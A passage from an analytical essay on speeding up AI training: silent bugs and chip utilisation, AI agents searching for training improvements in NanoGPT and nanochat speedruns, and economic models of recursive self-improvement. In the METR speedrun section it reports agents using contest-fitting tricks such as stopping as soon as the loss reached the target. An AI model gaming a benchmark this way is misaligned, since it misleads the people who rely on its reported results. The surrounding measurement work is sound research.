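Engineers can recover much of this loss with time. Wan and colleagues report that engineers kept replacing the training code with faster versions during two of ByteDance's runs. Utilisation rose 1.25-fold in a conventional model and 1.58-fold in a mixture-of-experts model. Both runs started with code that Wan and colleagues call naive, so these gains include the easiest improvements.

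### Bugs that do not stop the run

Some bugs slow a run without stopping it. Jiang and colleagues noticed that utilisation gradually declined during training, although the arithmetic in each step took as long as before. The extra time therefore had to come from communication. Network speed hadn't changed either, so they suspected that some chips were starting their data exchange late and making the others wait.

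A smaller experiment confirmed this. Different chips lagged at different times, and the gaps grew as training went on. The researchers traced the delays to irregular interruptions in the program, including garbage collection, in which Python pauses to free unused memory. A pause on any chip holds up all the others. After they changed or removed the responsible code, the decline largely disappeared.

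Jiang and colleagues report only a combined gain for this fix and better data loading, which was 1.02x in their test on 256 chips. The fix probably helped more in long runs on thousands of chips, where more machines can cause a delay and the gaps have longer to grow. Beam's developers prevent the same problem by making all chips collect garbage at the same time, once every 50 steps.

Other bugs can make the model less accurate without slowing training. In data parallelism, for example, the chips must add up their separate corrections to the model. If a programmer leaves out that addition, each chip uses only its own corrections, but the program keeps running and the loss may still fall. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool for finding such errors. The tool detected 11 known bugs in two widely used NVIDIA training libraries, along with three new ones that NVIDIA confirmed.

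These errors are hard to find because nobody knows what the correct result of a new training run should be. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) divides silent bugs into nine categories and finds that eight have no general test. Engineers instead compare two versions of a calculation that should give the same result. Meta fixed several numerical problems in Llama 3 by comparing the loss across different ways of dividing the same training among chips. Reflection checks new routines against a simple reference version. While moving to its new chips, it found an error in a fast attention routine that affected one size of attention head, and it chose a different size for Beam.

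None of these reports gives the amount of compute the corrections saved. Fixing a bug that leaves the reducible loss 1% too high is equivalent to using about 1.11x as much compute, by the loss formula in the first section, and many published improvements are no larger. A team without a correct run for comparison could overlook a 1% difference.

Faulty chips can also damage a training run by occasionally returning wrong results without an error message. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected this to affect the training of its largest model every week or two. One wrong value can spread to every chip when the chips combine their corrections to the model. Google's later system immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares the results from each chip. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of testing to find the faulty machines. Wan and colleagues say that NVIDIA's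 diagnostic tool catches only 70% of such faults in their clusters.

### Why these gains rarely appear in measures of progress

The pretraining studies measure compute in operations, so even doubling utilisation leaves their compute-equivalent gain at 1x. Fixing a bug can lower the loss, but a comparison between two published methods normally assumes that both programs work correctly. If only one program has a bug, fixing it looks like an advantage of the method.

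Some improvements don't directly raise any factor in the product. Collecting statistics from about 6,000 chips used to take Beam's developers around 15 seconds each time, so they did it only once every 100 steps. They cut the time to about one second and used the time saved to collect them ten times as often. Training ran no faster, but engineers could notice problems sooner.

Most published costs also leave out abandoned work. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and test runs. If a developer found bugs earlier and abandoned fewer runs, the savings would not show up in such a figure.

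Wrong assumptions about utilisation can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. When a developer doesn't disclose its training compute, an outsider may estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation. Anyone who assumed 40% utilisation for Beam would have overestimated its pretraining compute almost threefold, since the run achieved about 14% of peak, including interruptions. Beam's training methods would then look about a third as efficient as they were.

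## AI agents that search for small improvements

People who look for small gains in training code spend most of their time on ideas that fail. One contributor to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that one record took about 20 hours of tinkering before anything seemed to work. Researchers have now given much of this search to AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. An agent can try hundreds of changes in two days. The gains so far are real but small, and most come from tuning settings or combining already published techniques.

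### How the search works

The best-known system is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent works on about 630 lines of training code. It makes a change, trains a small model for five minutes on one chip and measures the loss. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

This allows about twelve experiments an hour. VentureBeat describes an overnight run in which 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a unit that allows comparison between models with different tokenisers. *Auto-research*, from adlrocha's newsletter, describes a 10.5-hour session with a gain of the same size. The largest improvement in that session came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The agent also found that a group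 of parameters had no regularisation (a restraint on how large parameters can grow), which skilled developers had overlooked for months.

Automated searches of this kind are older than language models. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of methods that search for good network designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. He conceded on Hacker News that, without more specific instructions, the agent does something like tuning settings. A commenter there argued that Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to test, would have found most of the changes much faster.

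### Twenty changes worth 0.6% each

Karpathy left the agent to improve a 12-layer model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. He then applied them all to a 24-layer model in his nanochat project. According to nanochat's log, the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, a speed-up of 1.12x.

If the 20 changes multiply in full, the average gain g satisfies

g²⁰ = 2.02 ÷ 1.80 = 1.122, so g ≈ 1.0058

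or about 0.6% per change. At that size a tenfold speed-up would need about 400 changes. With one success in every 35 trials, the agent would need about 14,000 trials, provided that later improvements were as easy to find as the first ones.

Most of the gain probably came from training on less text. The new run used 8.7 tokens for each parameter that the project counts, compared with 9.5 before. If the number of parameters stayed the same, this 1.09x reduction in text accounts for about three-quarters of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, and faster training steps account for the rest.

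The project's record table shows how the agent's work compares with other improvements.

| Date (2026) | Hours | Speed-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | | First record |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 1.04x | 8-bit arithmetic |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 1.05x | Batches twice as large |
| 4 March | 2.02 | 1.37x | New dataset |
| 9 March | 1.80 | 1.12x | Autoresearch, first round |
| 14 March | 1.65 | 1.09x | Autoresearch, second round |

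The two rounds of autoresearch together give a 1.22x speed-up, less than the one dataset change that nanochat lists. Karpathy had tried three other datasets, and each made the model worse. A user named ddudek then found that NVIDIA's ClimbMix worked. On a logarithmic scale, the new dataset accounts for about half of the total speed-up since January and the agent for a third.

Karpathy confirmed the second round on Hacker News, and a summary of the project by RepoPilot dates it to March 14. This time he told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent did more tuning and tried several changes to the network, two of which, the "smear gate" and "backout", helped. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists both among the improvements that speedrun contestants had made, with estimated savings of 1.5 and 2 seconds. They were the main changes in records 34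 and 40. The agent did not invent them, but it had to adapt them to different code.

In June, CLS (2026) claimed in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that the company Recursive's system had achieved the best results on both nanochat and the NanoGPT speedrun, though Recursive had not adapted it to either.

### Lucky results and larger models

An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some changes that do nothing. Suppose that none of 700 changes has any effect and that scores differ only by chance. The first trial has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score, the second has a one-in-three chance of being the best of three, and so on. The expected number of changes the agent keeps is

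1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The progress would look convincing on a chart, because the best score so far can only improve, but it would disappear when someone ran the final code again. Stockfish's developers guard against this by testing each patch over thousands of games. An agent that trains a model only once per change has much weaker evidence that the change helped.

Karpathy's 1.12x has better support than that, because he measured it on a larger model and averaged five runs. He had also trained the previous recipe seven times, with scores from 0.251 to 0.268, three of them below GPT-2's 0.2565. With the agent's changes, the average score rose from 0.257 to 0.269 even though training was shorter. Judged by test scores, he could have shortened training further, but the loss had barely improved, from 0.71854 to 0.71808. The 1.12x may therefore understate the gain in test scores.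 It also measures the combined effect of 20 changes, some of which may contribute nothing.

The gains carried over from 12 layers to 24, but the best batch size can change with model size. Halving the batch size produced the largest gain in the overnight session. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that the batch size he tuned on 12-layer models was too small for a 26-layer one, and doubling it gave him a record. Part of the difference comes from the five-minute limit, because smaller batches allow more updates in a short run. adlrocha also notes that the best settings for five minutes on one type of chip will not suit another.

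A commenter on Hacker News raised the related worry that a change may speed up the first five minutes of training but leave the model worse at the end of a long run. Another suggested fitting a curve to each run and retesting promising changes in longer runs, which would take more compute. Even nanochat's full run takes only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 300 times fewer than the run that Gundlach and colleagues took as the 2023 frontier. Karpathy expects frontier developers to test ideas on small models and promote the best ones to larger and larger scales. Some changes would then fail at each larger scale.

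Adding chips speeds up the search, but less than proportionally. When another team gave the agent 16 chips instead of one, it reached the same result in an eighth of the time, so each hour of chip time achieved half as much.

### Prime Intellect's two-week test

The company Prime Intellect tried a much larger search in spring 2026. It used a track of the NanoGPT speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimiser, the starting values and related settings, and the winner is whoever reaches the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs over two weeks, using 14,000 hours on H200 chips. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2,950. The human record was 2,990, so the better agent cut the number of steps by 2%.

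At nanochat's quoted price of $3 per H100-hour, the chip time would have cost about $42,000, though Prime Intellect used machines that would otherwise have been idle. Two contributors to the main speedrun track, who set 25 records between them, told METR that they had each spent $3,000–4,000 on chips in total. The tracks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the agents used a great many experiments in place of human judgement.

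The agents also depended on other people's ideas. They could read the proposals that human contestants were publishing at the time, and the Opus agent's best recipe relied on one of these, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon. The agent found that proposal only because the researchers had restarted it after it stopped working. In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. Opus repeatedly declared the search finished and waited for instructions, and it spent about 22 hours of its first session waiting. The GPT-5.5 agent almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

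Both agents tended to add components and rarely tested whether the earlier ones were still useful. Prime Intellect therefore had them ablate the whole recipe, removing one component at a time. A thorough round of ablation, with some settings retuned, saved the Opus agent about 20 steps, a third of its final 60-step lead, because several components had been doing harm. Even if each change helped when the agent added it, the full list can evidently end up worse than a shorter one.

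### Can agents do it without the answers?

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models on the same track without internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second at 2,920 steps, closing 54%, and most models closed less than 40%.

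GPT-5.5 closed only 8% of the gap, finishing at 3,234 steps. In the spring, when it could read human proposals, it had reached 2,950. Losing that access is probably not the whole explanation, because the August run lasted about a day, while the spring run took many days over two weeks. The agents may also remember useful methods from their training data. According to Prime Intellect, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best recipes all resembled published work.

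Most of the models had similar ideas, but the better ones tested them more carefully. Weak models rejected an idea after one unlucky run, or took a bug in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 discarded a useful change twice in this way. Strong models tested borderline changes from three random starting points and used all eight only for promising ones. In 42 of about 100 runs, the agent discovered that repeating a training run from the same starting point also changed the loss, but much less than a new starting point did. It could then detect smaller differences between two recipes by comparing them from the same starting point, which is also the purpose of Stockfish's paired games.

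Strong models also rechecked old results after changing the recipe. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, removed two components that had produced the previous record, because a new form of normalisation overlapped with them and made them useless. Fable 5 also found pairs of changes that each made the model worse alone but improved it together. An agent that keeps or rejects one change at a time can't find such pairs.

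One of Kimi K3's experiments shows why agents still have to test changes by training the model. Kimi K3 searched for better constants in Muon's approximation. In its simulation, the standard constants left the strengths of an update's directions between 0.68 and 1.13, while the new ones brought them almost exactly to 1. But in real training, the new constants gave a slightly higher loss, 3.289 instead of 3.287.

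The ranking of models is less certain than the difference between the best and the worst. Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is much larger than that, at 194 steps, but many of the gaps between lower-ranked models are smaller. Prime Intellect also usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

### Agents compared with human contributors

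In 2025, agents did poorly on similar tasks even when the speed-ups were known to exist. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark gave agents the code for one NanoGPT record and tested whether they could match the next. Without hints, they recovered less than 20% of the human speed-up. They did even worse when they had to build on their own earlier code instead of starting each time from a human record. This matters because an agent's small gains compound only if it can build on its own earlier work.

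The later NanoGPT-Bench, from the company Intology, gave agents about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips without internet access. The agents recovered 9.3% of the progress humans had made in five months, mostly by tuning settings, according to Backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*. Fable 5's 82% is far higher, but Prime Intellect used newer models, gave them more time and let them change only the optimiser and its settings. The two percentages also measure progress from different starting points.

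Agents have also contributed to the official NanoGPT record. In its April 2026 note, METR found that four of 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated each record's main idea on a four-step scale from shallow (such as a software update) to breakthrough (Muon), and rated all four agent records shallow or moderate. One of them fixed a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code silently ignored a setting for the attention window.

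METR credits shallow and moderate ideas with most of the total speed-up, roughly 21x of 31x, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. It also found that the four agent records looked much like a random sample of recent human ones. With so few cases, METR couldn't tell whether agents have fewer deep ideas than people do. It is also unknown how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed them.

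METR avoided some of these problems in July by running six models itself. Each started from record 78, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR then reran each reportedly faster solution more than 40 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had appeared to improve steadily, but their final code was no faster than the original. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 of about 1%.

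These totals are smaller than the sums of the individual gains. METR's estimates for the individual changes add up to about 1.9% for Opus 4.8 and about 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Logarithms of such small gains are almost the same as the percentages, so the retained shares are about 0.8 and 0.6. As with Stockfish, overlap and lucky early measurements could both contribute to the shortfall.

METR compares agents with people by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR rounds its estimate of human costs to $2,500 per 1% improvement, so $10,000 would buy about 4% from a person, compared with 1.5% from Opus 4.8. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The Opus 4.8 figure would be $14,400 if a 1% improvement cost $10,000 in human labour, and $120 if it cost $1,000. METR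 says its set-up was wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost in most runs, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to much larger gains.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected ideas included tricks that fitted the contest too closely, such as stopping as soon as the loss reached the target. Some of the accepted ideas were good. For example, GPT-5.5 studied its own timing logs and rewrote the code that loads the text, which made training about 0.4% faster. The maintainer called this the "coolest one". But GPT-5.5 spent much of its effort on about 650 variants of a few settings, and the maintainer thought such changes would be less useful in other models.

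None of this measures how much faster people work with an agent's help. METR regards that as a separate question and says the speed-up could still be large.

### A faster kernel and a 52x speed-up

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applied a similar search to a production system. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions are changed further. Among other results, AlphaEvolve produced a matrix multiplication routine (a kernel) for Gemini's training that ran 23% faster than the version engineers had tuned. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

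Amdahl's law explains the difference between the two figures. If the kernel took a share p of the training time and became 1.23 times as fast, then

(1 − p) + p/1.23 = 0.99

which gives p ≈ 0.053. The kernel therefore took about 5% of the run. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's time to zero, training would have become only 1.06 times as fast. A 1% saving is still valuable on a large run, since it shortens 60 days by more than 14 hours. But an agent that improved one kernel after another would run into the ceiling on utilisation long before it reached a tenfold speed-up.

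Anthropic reports far larger numbers from a test in which its models speed up a piece of training code. The average speed-up was about 3x in May 2025 and about 52x in April 2026. This is strong evidence that the models became better at optimising code, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

Prime Intellect points out that the test uses a small model on ordinary processors, so the agent doesn't have to coordinate thousands of chips. A 52x speed-up is also possible only if the original code is slow, as it was in the tabular speedrun. A frontier run at 40% utilisation could become at most 2.5x faster by running the same operations more quickly, and its engineers have already made the easy improvements. When newer agents started from well-tuned code in METR's test, they gained at most 1.5%. METR also warns that agents may do well on textbook problems without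 being able to improve highly optimised code.

The 3x and 52x also can't be multiplied together, because both measure progress on the same task. The later models repeated the earlier models' gains and then went further. If Anthropic had instead used every new model to improve the production code, each could have added only the improvements the previous one had missed.

### Where there is no score to improve

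All of these searches rely on a score that a program can calculate quickly. Even with such a score, agents' results vary widely. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tested how well 16 coding agents could speed up 32 programs. Each agent produced correct code for at least 26 of them, so correctness did little to distinguish the agents. The two agents from Anthropic made 22 or more programs at least twice as fast, while each of the others did so for 8 to 17. Among the other agents' correct programs, 30% had a speedup of less than 1.25x. Results also varied between runs of the same agent. The standard deviation of the overall score was 2.5 points for one model and 4.4 for another.

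The engineering around a large model is harder for agents. *InfraDev* (2026) gave six agents real development tasks in AI infrastructure, with eight chips and 2.5 hours per task. The best agent, GPT-6 Sol, solved 38.9% of the tasks, and the weakest solved 25.0%. The agents solved 26% to 53% of the tasks on training systems, but each solved only one in ten on inference systems, which run finished models. An agent that finds a promising change in a small training script may therefore need a person to build it into a production system.

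In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no such score. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents wrote the code and ran the experiments without human engineering help. The researchers who had written the papers judged the agents' two results and rejected both. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave a similar result.

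Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail at such work, and the judges had already spent months on their own answers. The result still matches the speedruns, where agents could run experiments for days but produced no new method. Searching for small gains suits agents because they don't have to decide which question to ask, and a failed attempt may take only five minutes on one chip.

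## Whether faster research makes the gains feed on themselves

AI agents can speed up progress without discovering anything themselves. When agents write code and restart failed runs, researchers can test more ideas, and some of those ideas improve the next model. If the better model speeds up research again, progress could accelerate without adding staff or chips. Many people call this recursive self-improvement. METR (2026) notes that some use the term for any such feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential.

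### One year at three research speeds

Suppose software efficiency rises 3x a year, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining. That equals about six compounding gains of 1.2x, or one every two months. If research runs s times as fast and improvements arrive s times as often, the annual factor becomes 3^s.

| Research speed | Gains of 1.2x in a year | Software progress in a year | Time to a tenfold gain |
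|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 | 3x | 25 months |
| 1.2x | 7 | 3.7x | 21 months |
| 2x | 12 | 9x | 13 months |

Research that runs 20% faster adds about one small gain a year, and research that runs twice as fast adds six. Doubling the speed of research less than doubles the pace of AI progress as a whole, because part of that progress comes from training on more chips. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, effective compute grows 13.5x a year at normal research speed and 40.5x at double speed, which is 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

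The table also assumes that improvements remain equally easy to find, which becomes less likely as researchers work through the easy ones sooner.

### From more code to more releases

A tool that makes one stage of the work much faster may add little to the final output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of such a speedup is lost before the final output, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone on an assigned task.

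| Measure | Level after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the gain in commits reached releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review it. A simple version for one stage, with equal weights assumed for both inputs, is

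output = (½ X⁻³ + ½ H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in and H is human effort. Both start at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26% unless people also do more. Several such stages in a row can turn a very large gain into a small one.

The study is a limited guide to AI research. The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, and the data leave out most internal company software, including the code AI developers use for training. A software release also differs from a research result. But the loss continued after release. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps increased, while total use of those apps in their first three months did not.

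Anthropic reports a similar bottleneck. As Claude writes more of the company's code, human code review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

Test scores may not reflect such constraints. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model reruns the code behind published papers and confirms the results. AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development.

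In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible because, even if the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have been only 1.35 times as fast. The futurist Ramez Naam, in a guest essay for the newsletter Noahpinion, points out that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completed none autonomously.

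Staff surveys give higher figures. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about 4x as productive, according to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, while technical workers in a METR survey reported 1.4x to 2x. These estimates are hard to interpret. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research will accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

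### When does progress sustain itself?

To find out whether a speed-up would feed on itself, forecasters compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research that produces it:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Both growth rates are logarithmic. If software efficiency and research input both triple in a year, r is 1. If efficiency triples while research input only doubles, r is log 3 ÷ log 2, or about 1.6. Each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r.

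Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to a future in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so

next doubling time ÷ last doubling time = 2^(1/r − 1)

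Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth stays exponential.

One example starts with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Progress slows if each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, but accelerates if each takes only 1.5 times as many.

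| | Fading | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for the first three doublings | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Number of AI researchers | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months for each doubling | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| r | 0.63 | 1.71 |

In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which the formula gives infinite progress. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress before then, though they don't know when.

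Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 32 times as efficient in ten months. The model starts from full automation, when Eth and Davidson expect AI to supply far more research labour than people do. They estimate that the chips needed to train a frontier model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

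### Harder ideas and limited experiments

A single increase in research effort speeds up software progress only temporarily. Suppose r is 1, research input and software efficiency both triple every year, and a new tool then permanently doubles research input. In the first year, software improves 5x, compared with 3x without the tool and 9x in the earlier table. It improves 3.4x in the second year and 3.1x in the third. Software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would have been without the tool, but the annual rate returns to 3x. To sustain the higher rate, the feedback loop would have to make research input grow faster every year.

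As researchers use up the easier ideas, each further doubling takes more work, which lowers r. Estimates of r vary widely between fields. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. They consider computer vision the most relevant of these fields, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so r may not be above 1 even there.

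The NanoGPT speedrun may make r look higher than it is. METR found no clear increase in the work needed for each 1% improvement. If that continued, each doubling of speed would take the same amount of work and double the number of AI researchers available for the next one, which would imply a very high r. But contestants took many of their ideas from published papers, and METR's estimate leaves out the work that produced those papers. Contestants could also run out of published ideas.

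Research also requires chips for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Better software could multiply the number of AI researchers much faster than companies can build data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading AI company will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, and those workers would all need chips to test their ideas.

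Suppose that research labour and experiment compute contribute equally:

research input = √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 1.41x. An r of 1.4 then has the same effect as an r of 0.7 without the compute limit, so progress slows. If labour is harder to substitute for compute than this estimate assumes, the benefit of adding labour falls even faster as labour grows.

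Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many. In the formula, both labour and the number of experiments then double, which restores the full feedback. This works only if experiments that use less compute remain informative. Researchers who have to test an idea in a model as large as the current best one may still have to wait months for the result.

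Economists have tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute. One attempt used changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive.

### Does growing compute inflate r?

Estimates of r assume that research produced the measured gains in efficiency. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks this overstates what research contributed, because most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated came from two changes whose benefits grow with training compute. If developers could no longer increase that compute, this source of progress would stop, and r would be lower.

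Ho also sees an error in the other direction. Many estimates of r assume software progress of 3x a year, but his best guess is now 10x. With research growth unchanged, that would raise r by a factor of log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1. He considers the net effect unclear but leans against an explosion because he expects compute to be a strong constraint. He still puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a single year at about 15%.

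Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent improvements inflate estimates of r but argues that the error is probably small. In his example, which uses invented numbers, developers discover mixture-of-experts designs when these save a factor of 1.1, then make their training runs a thousand times larger, at which point the designs save a factor of 4. Attributing the whole 4x to research would badly overestimate r, because the gain would have stayed at 1.1x with fixed compute.

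Davidson thinks AI companies measure progress over much shorter periods. In his second example, a company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the measured gain is

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3x

which he rounds to 3x. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

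Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, correcting the gain from 3.3x to 2.5x lowers r by 24%. An estimate of 1.4 falls to 1.07, still just above the threshold, while an estimate of 1.2 falls to 0.91. In Davidson's example of the thousandfold increase, r would fall by 93% if all progress had come from that one design. His argument therefore depends heavily on how companies measure progress. He is guessing how they do this, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check.

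Even the corrected test uses methods that researchers found while compute was growing. As Forethought points out, larger experiments can make a scale-dependent improvement easier to notice, because its advantage over the old method is bigger. Researchers might never have found some of the 2026 methods with fixed compute, and no later test of those methods can show how many.

Progress could also be faster than the past suggests. Developers may have concentrated on methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that make better use of small runs. Forethought adds that the improvements available at future scales could be more numerous or larger than past ones. There is little direct evidence for either possibility.

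### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole feedback loop, including the period before AI can do research alone. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Their condition for progress to sustain its own acceleration is

r × research gain per point × points gained from better software > 1

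The research gain is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point. The last term is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), estimated at 6.5. Assuming r is 1, because software efficiency and research input both seemed to grow about threefold a year, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach the threshold.

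The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity has risen by an average of about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about nine times as productive over those 16 points.

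By this estimate, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain its own acceleration. Naam puts the figure at 5–10 times. This multiple depends mainly on how much AI helps researchers. Using the 1.4x to 2x from METR's survey instead of 4x gives 2–4% a point, and the loop would then have to be roughly three to seven times as strong. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x figure is very likely an overestimate. They add that total research output rises less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input.

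Other parts of the calculation are just as uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If this made research input grow much faster without a similar rise in software progress, r would be below 1. The 6.5-point figure rests on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute, which may not hold if the gains from algorithms depend on scale. In their note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

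Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, which the average would not show. AI that can only complete a line of code may do little for research, while a slightly better model that can run experiments may do much more. The 9% figure is evidence that progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration over this period, but the possible upward trend makes it weaker evidence about the next few years.

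Naam is more sceptical because AI still needs frequent help with real research. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, grouped by how long they would take a person. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview achieved the same rate on three-hour tasks in METR's coding benchmark.

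Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable. A 15-minute limit on unassisted work also doesn't cap how much AI can speed up a team, because a researcher may correct an agent once and save several hours. But the limit does make it unlikely that current models could carry out long research projects alone. Naam expects AI models to do so eventually, but thinks runaway acceleration would still require a major conceptual breakthrough.

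### Fast engineering with limits

An acceleration could also stop if AI improves only some parts of model training. By Amdahl's law, the parts it doesn't improve limit the total gain. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which ends unless AI starts to improve those parts too. A spurt can also end when the improved part reaches a limit, such as a chip's peak speed.

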